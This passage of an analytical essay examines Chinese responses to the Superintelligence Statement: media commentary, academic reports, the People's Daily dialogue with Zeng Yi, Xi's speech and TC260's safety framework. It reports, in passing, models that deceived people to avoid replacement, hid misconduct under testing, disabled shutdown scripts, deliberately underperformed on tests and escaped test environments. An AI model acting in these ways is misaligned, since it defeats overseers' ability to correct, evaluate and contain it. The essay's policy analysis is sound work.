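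GeekPark's 2023 article on the pause letter was openly hostile. The headline said that the letter had raised a good question but was "more like performance art" (更像一场行为艺术), and the summary called it the first big public farce of the era before artificial general intelligence. The journalists agreed that people should take AI safety seriously, but they thought a six-month halt naive and impractical, and pointed out that developers were then queuing for access to GPT-4. They quoted a comparison with trying to stop Ford from mass-producing the Model A. Their list of well-known signatories included nobody from mainland China, so readers would have seen the matter as a dispute among foreigners.

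GeekPark reposted the article on 29 September 2026, apparently as an archive piece, with the original date at the top. The article does not comment on the Superintelligence Statement, and only some of its criticism applies to it. The objection that six months is an arbitrary length does not apply, because the statement's prohibition has no end date. The charge of impracticality is harder to answer, since an open-ended prohibition would be more difficult to enforce than a short pause, and competitors would gain more by breaking it.

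### What Chinese academics made of it

Few Chinese academics seem to have replied to the statement directly, and Zeng is the clearest example of one who did. Peng and Zeng open by asking why so many scientists and public figures had signed it, and Zeng explains sympathetically that they feared a system people could neither understand nor control. He doesn't say there that he signed it, or that governments should adopt the prohibition.

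A team under the philosopher Yang Qingfeng at Fudan University in Shanghai cites the statement in a report for the World AI Conference in July 2026, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The citation is in a footnote, as an example of scientists' warnings, with more than 130,000 signatures by 5 February 2026. The next footnote cites the Red Lines Call. The team neither endorses nor rejects the prohibition, and makes a separate argument.

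Their main claim is that superintelligence would be a break with earlier AI, not just a more capable version of it. Conventional risk management identifies a danger, estimates its likelihood and severity, and then sets controls. Yang and colleagues think this fails for superintelligence because the danger develops inside the relationship between people and machines and changes the people themselves. They call this "spherical risk" (球状风险), after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described human life as taking place within shared spaces, or spheres. Their main example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and later killed himself, and whose father then sued Google. The case illustrates harm that grows through a relationship, but it involves an existing chatbot, so it can't show that superintelligence would be different in kind.

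If Yang and colleagues are right that nobody can estimate the probabilities, scientists could hardly meet the statement's first condition, a consensus that superintelligence is safe, and the prohibition might never end. The Fudan team doesn't draw this conclusion, but instead proposes an ethical contract between people and AI systems. Software would monitor the relationship for "ethical friction" and suspend any action that caused a conflict, and people would then deliberate and make the final decision. This would work only if the AI system accepted the suspension, and people worried about loss of control doubt that it would.

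Yang had worked on the subject before the statement existed. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, came out on 20 September, a month too early to be a reply. He reviewed four scientific responses to catastrophic risk:

- Bengio's "scientist AI", which Yang reports is often considered too idealistic.
- Superalignment, meaning methods for keeping a superintelligence in line with human values. Yang finds the logic sound but sees a paradox in expecting the weak to defeat the strong.
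- Feeding large models synthetic data so that their performance collapses, which would slow the development of superintelligence. Yang calls this controversial.
- Using data distillation to weaken a superintelligence.

None of these is a legal prohibition, though the third would also slow development, by sabotage. Yang's own proposal is that a superintelligence's highest principle should be to treat human beings as ends. It would shut down if people ordered it to, without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself. This is close to what the Beijing red lines were meant to secure, but Yang assumes a superintelligence that already exists and has accepted the principle. Supporters of the prohibition would reply that they want developers to wait because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence accept it.

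Other Chinese experts gave similar warnings around the same time without referring to the statement. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, with contributions from around 40 experts. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, they warned of risks to "even human survival" and of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. Concordia AI also reported that an expert at a leading national security think tank had warned of loss of control and of AI leading great powers to misjudge one another. The concern behind the statement was thus respectable in China, but neither warning shows support for a prohibition.

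The most forceful sceptic is Zhu Songchun (朱松纯), who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In *朱松纯两万字演讲*, a long lecture published in July 2026, Zhu (2026) describes talk of human extinction as one of three misjudgements that companies have used to attract investment. The other two are that large language models amount to general intelligence and that it will emerge if developers make the models bigger. He mentions scientists who jointly called for a pause on large models, which fits the 2023 letter better than the 2025 statement, but he names neither. His lecture, too, is therefore not a direct response to the 2025 statement, although the criticism would apply to both texts.

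Zhu argues that a company benefits from making its technology sound dangerous, because investors take danger as a sign of power. His example is Anthropic, which said its Mythos 5 model was too risky for general release and then, he says, used the resulting scarcity to seek a trillion-dollar valuation. He says people in the industry call this "Oppenheimer-style marketing". He also sees a national strategy behind it, in which Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington use the race for general intelligence to draw the world's capital into American data centres and chips. Zhu agrees that AI safety and regulation matter, but he objects to exaggerating the danger into a threat of extinction.

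Zhu's theory may well be right about how some companies advertise, but it explains the Superintelligence Statement much less well. If warnings of extinction were mainly a way to raise money, the heads of the big American laboratories would probably have signed, and FLI found that none of the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed as professors. Of the signatories, Peng Zhang fits the theory best, because his company has since gone public in Hong Kong. But there is no evidence that he signed to impress investors, and a promise not to build the most powerful kind of AI seems unlikely to impress them.

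## How Party media and the government responded, and what the signatories did next

The Superintelligence Statement reached the Communist Party's main newspaper eleven weeks after its release. On 9 January 2026, People's Daily ran a conversation on page 7 between Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, and Zeng Yi. The headline was "Why is the whole world paying attention to superintelligence?" (为何全球关注超级人工智能).

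### The People's Daily dialogue

Peng brings up the statement in his first question, but neither he nor Zeng names it or FLI. They also don't mention the two conditions for lifting the prohibition, or that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed. A reader who knew nothing else would probably have taken the statement for a foreign initiative. They would probably also have thought it milder than it was, because Peng describes it as a call to postpone (暂缓) development.

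Zeng explains the signatories' worries by distinguishing two kinds of AI. He describes general AI as a tool that approaches or reaches human ability, and superintelligence as something close to a living being, which surpasses people in every respect and has a consciousness of its own. FLI's definition requires only that a system outperform people. Zeng's is easier to reject, because a sceptic can deny that machines will ever be conscious. But a system without consciousness might still outwit people, and the research Zeng cites doesn't depend on consciousness. In it, language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they realised they were being tested.

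Peng then offers the common reassurance that people have learned to manage every earlier technological revolution and have benefited overall. Zeng replies that earlier technologies were tools, whereas superintelligence might think for itself. He argues that even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic once a very capable system acted on it. He expects a mismatch because models learn from online data full of bad human behaviour. This is the weakest step in his argument, since a system can learn what lying looks like without being disposed to lie.

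Zeng says that repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can deal with familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation. But he doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers, would work for superintelligence. He would like such a system to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. He calls this an ideal and doesn't explain how anyone would achieve it.

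In the last and most political question, Peng says that some developed countries have the accelerator "pressed to the floor" (油门踩到底) and asks how to stop blind competition from ending in loss of control. Zeng wants an effective international institution and says that all states, especially developed countries with advanced technology, must prevent reckless development of superintelligence without rules. China officially calls itself a developing country, so Zeng's wording puts the emphasis on the United States and its allies.

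Zeng ends by saying that it would be better to slow down slightly and make safety solid than to rush into irreversible danger, which is well short of calling for a prohibition. Much of what he says is about how to develop superintelligence safely. He says that building the first one might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would.

China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), on 13 February. Its editor's note describes the statement more accurately, as a call for a temporary "prohibition", which is closer to the wording FLI used in Hardin. But the editors cut the research on deceptive models and Peng's questions, including the remark about the accelerator. They also made the account of who was to blame less pointed by changing "developed countries" to "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China.

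The dialogue shows that editors at the Party's main newspaper considered the statement fit to discuss and that a scientist could warn of catastrophe there, but not that the Party agreed with him. It was an interview with an outside scholar, not an editorial, and slowing down "slightly" is compatible with a policy of promoting AI. Peng's contribution is probably a better guide to what the newspaper found useful in the subject, namely a global danger that reckless competitors abroad were making worse.

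### What the government said about human control

It is unclear whether any ministry or spokesperson commented on either statement. MIRI's memo, which collects official Chinese remarks on AI governance going back to 2017, includes none about them. MIRI would have had good reason to quote a favourable comment, but it might have left out a hostile one.

The government had asked for international rules before either statement came out. The July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, as quoted by MIRI, calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The same month, Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. Signatories of the Red Lines Call could support both requests, but such a framework wouldn't necessarily prohibit anything.

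On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that AI must always be under human control and that governments should keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). This was the second of his four main points, after innovation and growth. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In January, Zeng had asked for AI development to be somewhat slower.

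The conference's closing document, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has fifteen points. The seventh repeats the demand for human control. In the eighth, the conference asks leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and to put guardrails on their models. This is the closest the document comes to calling for a slowdown, but it doesn't define "prudence", and the point is mostly about threats to infrastructure such as power grids and banks. The document doesn't mention superintelligence, but Yang Qingfeng's team at Fudan released its report on the subject at one of the conference's forums on the day Xi spoke, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026).

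TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most detailed of the official texts. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, prepared it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the internet regulator and released it on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the previous version as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. Neither version is law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that the new version is "not mandatory", but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

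Principle 1.5 of the framework comes closest to the signatories' concerns. TC260 wants to prevent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, from getting out of control. It proposes laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The framework's sentence on these measures comes almost word for word from Xi's speech.

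The signatories want the same result. Taken literally, "always" would bar anyone from building a superintelligence without knowing how to control it, but TC260 doesn't draw this conclusion. It lists measures that regulators can apply while development continues, such as monitoring to find problems once they appear and emergency responses to deal with them. The signatories of the 2024 Beijing text wanted developers to prove that a system is safe before training it. The principle doesn't require this, and it sets no condition under which development has to stop. In the same chapter, TC260 calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

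The preface says that AI is already accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that the speed and direction of this development might exceed human foresight and control. The Beijing text would require explicit human approval for self-improvement, but TC260 again asks for less, calling only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕).

Even so, the framework describes the dangers much as the scientists do. It cites reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of test environments into real computer systems to improve their scores. TC260 also wants research on shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI. Such norms could eventually become red lines, but the framework only proposes studying them.

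The framework does contain red lines, but they concern what people do with a model rather than what the model is able to do. In an interview with Wen on the state broadcaster CCTV, reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said the framework prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models.

The meaning of 安全 is also still broad. TC260 counts unilateral export controls by "certain countries" (个别国家) that cut off supplies of chips and software among the risks to AI 安全. The same chapter therefore covers both American chip embargoes and models that resist shutdown. When Chinese officials offer to cooperate on AI 安全, they may want to discuss both.

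### The signatories in 2026

None of the four scientists seems to have lost standing over the warnings. Zeng gave a public lecture on AI governance at Peking University two weeks after the Superintelligence Statement (Yenching Academy, *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, 2025). By July 2026 he held a named chair at Renmin University's school of AI and still ran the Beijing institute.

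Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin remained prominent in IDAIS, whose April dialogue in London was about AI-enabled attacks. Governments can agree on this more easily than on superintelligence, because none wants criminals to have such tools. Three months later, the chair's statement in Shanghai likewise called for joint action against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI, and for global crisis mechanisms.

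At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July, Zeng again warned about extinction. He said there was a constant risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction, because people hadn't yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. The news site Guancha (观察者网) put the warning in its headline. Zeng added that no method would ever produce a completely safe AI, and concluded that people should never let AI make decisions for them. That conclusion is too strong, since people rely on plenty of things that aren't completely safe, but it makes more sense for irreversible decisions.

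Yao's remarks at the World AI Conference are much harder to establish. Sina's *83岁中科院院士姚期智喊话AI治理* (2026) reports that he called for ethical red lines, better regulation at home and common global standards, and that he wanted China to lead in the technology and share the benefits. But the article is labelled as AI-written, so it is poor evidence of what he said. If its account is broadly right, he was talking about deepfakes, data leaks and monopolies, not superintelligence.

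At the end of July, Xue gave People's Daily a long interview, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and called loss of control the most worrying. He said that misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear. In his view, people might treat AI as a partner but must keep ultimate control and never leave value judgments to it.

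Near the end of the interview, Xue himself raised the idea of a pause, saying that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. The interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, asked whether a pause could work. Xue didn't answer directly, but described a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become, and said that this "must be avoided". That is almost the Beijing red line on self-improvement, and firmer than the wording TC260 chose six weeks later. But he didn't mention the Red Lines Call, which he had signed, and he praised Xi's approach to AI governance at some length. He said there was little reason to expect more from the United States for now.

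### Rival readings of the signatures

MIRI takes the most hopeful view. In a memo that doesn't discuss the two 2025 statements, it cites earlier warnings by Zeng, Yao and Xue, and official speeches, as signs that China wants to coordinate on AI. Its best evidence is the official remarks. In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In 2024, Xi accepted one specific limit when he agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

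MIRI's reading is reasonable for an agreement on testing, sharing information or a few narrow red lines. The evidence is much weaker for an agreement to prohibit superintelligence. MIRI quotes Xi on loss of control but leaves out the part of his speech about seizing a historic opportunity for growth. Being able to shut down an AI system is also different from deciding not to build it. None of the officials in the memo proposes that China halt anything its own companies are doing.

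Other readings of these signatures are worth testing, though no named author seems to have argued for them in print. The simplest is that the scientists meant what they signed. Zeng is the strongest example. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term, and he said much the same at the World Peace Forum three years later. He has also repeated the warning to foreign diplomats, an American senator and Chinese newspaper readers, which he would be unlikely to do just for show. Xue's case is less clear because his public statements stay closer to government policy.

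Another possibility is that Beijing tolerated the signatures because they made China look responsible. The Carnegie study of CnAISDA gives this some support, since it found that the government backed the association mostly to have a place in global discussions. But if Beijing had wanted credit for the signatures, it would presumably have publicised them. Chinese state media hardly publicised them, and Xi did not mention the scientists' statements when he listed China's contributions to AI governance in his speech.

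He gave much more attention to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. It has 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, and is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). Its main purpose is to help developing countries gain access to AI. If Beijing wants a diplomatic showpiece, the organization is more useful than a petition by an American non-profit. The government may well have tolerated the signatures, but there is little sign that it used them.

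A suspicious reader could conclude that the Chinese signatories hoped to slow down American laboratories, since a halt would set the leader back most. Peng's remark about the accelerator shows that a Party newspaper can turn the issue against foreign competitors. But the prohibition would also apply to Chinese companies, including Z.ai, whose head signed the call for it. By September 2026, people at the American laboratories were asking for restraint too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling a race at all costs "absurd". These requests show that people can ask for a slowdown without wanting to hold back a foreign rival, though they don't show what anyone in China wanted a year earlier.

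In the same CCTV interview about the framework, the presenter said that heads of American technology companies were calling for slower training of large models, and that some described China's lead in AI as a danger to US national security. If Beijing saw such calls as a way to hold America back, Wen had a good opportunity to welcome them. Instead, he called the argument one-sided, denied that Chinese progress threatened the United States, and said nothing about whether anyone should slow down. China Daily left the exchange out of its English version.

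Asia Times doubts that the statement reflects Chinese opinion. It describes the signatories as mostly Western and contrasts their worries with Chinese discourse. Asia Times is probably right about the general mood, since Xue himself says that people in China are among the most positive about AI in the world. It is less accurate about scientists and officials, whose warnings about loss of control appeared in People's Daily, Xi's speech and a national framework within nine months.
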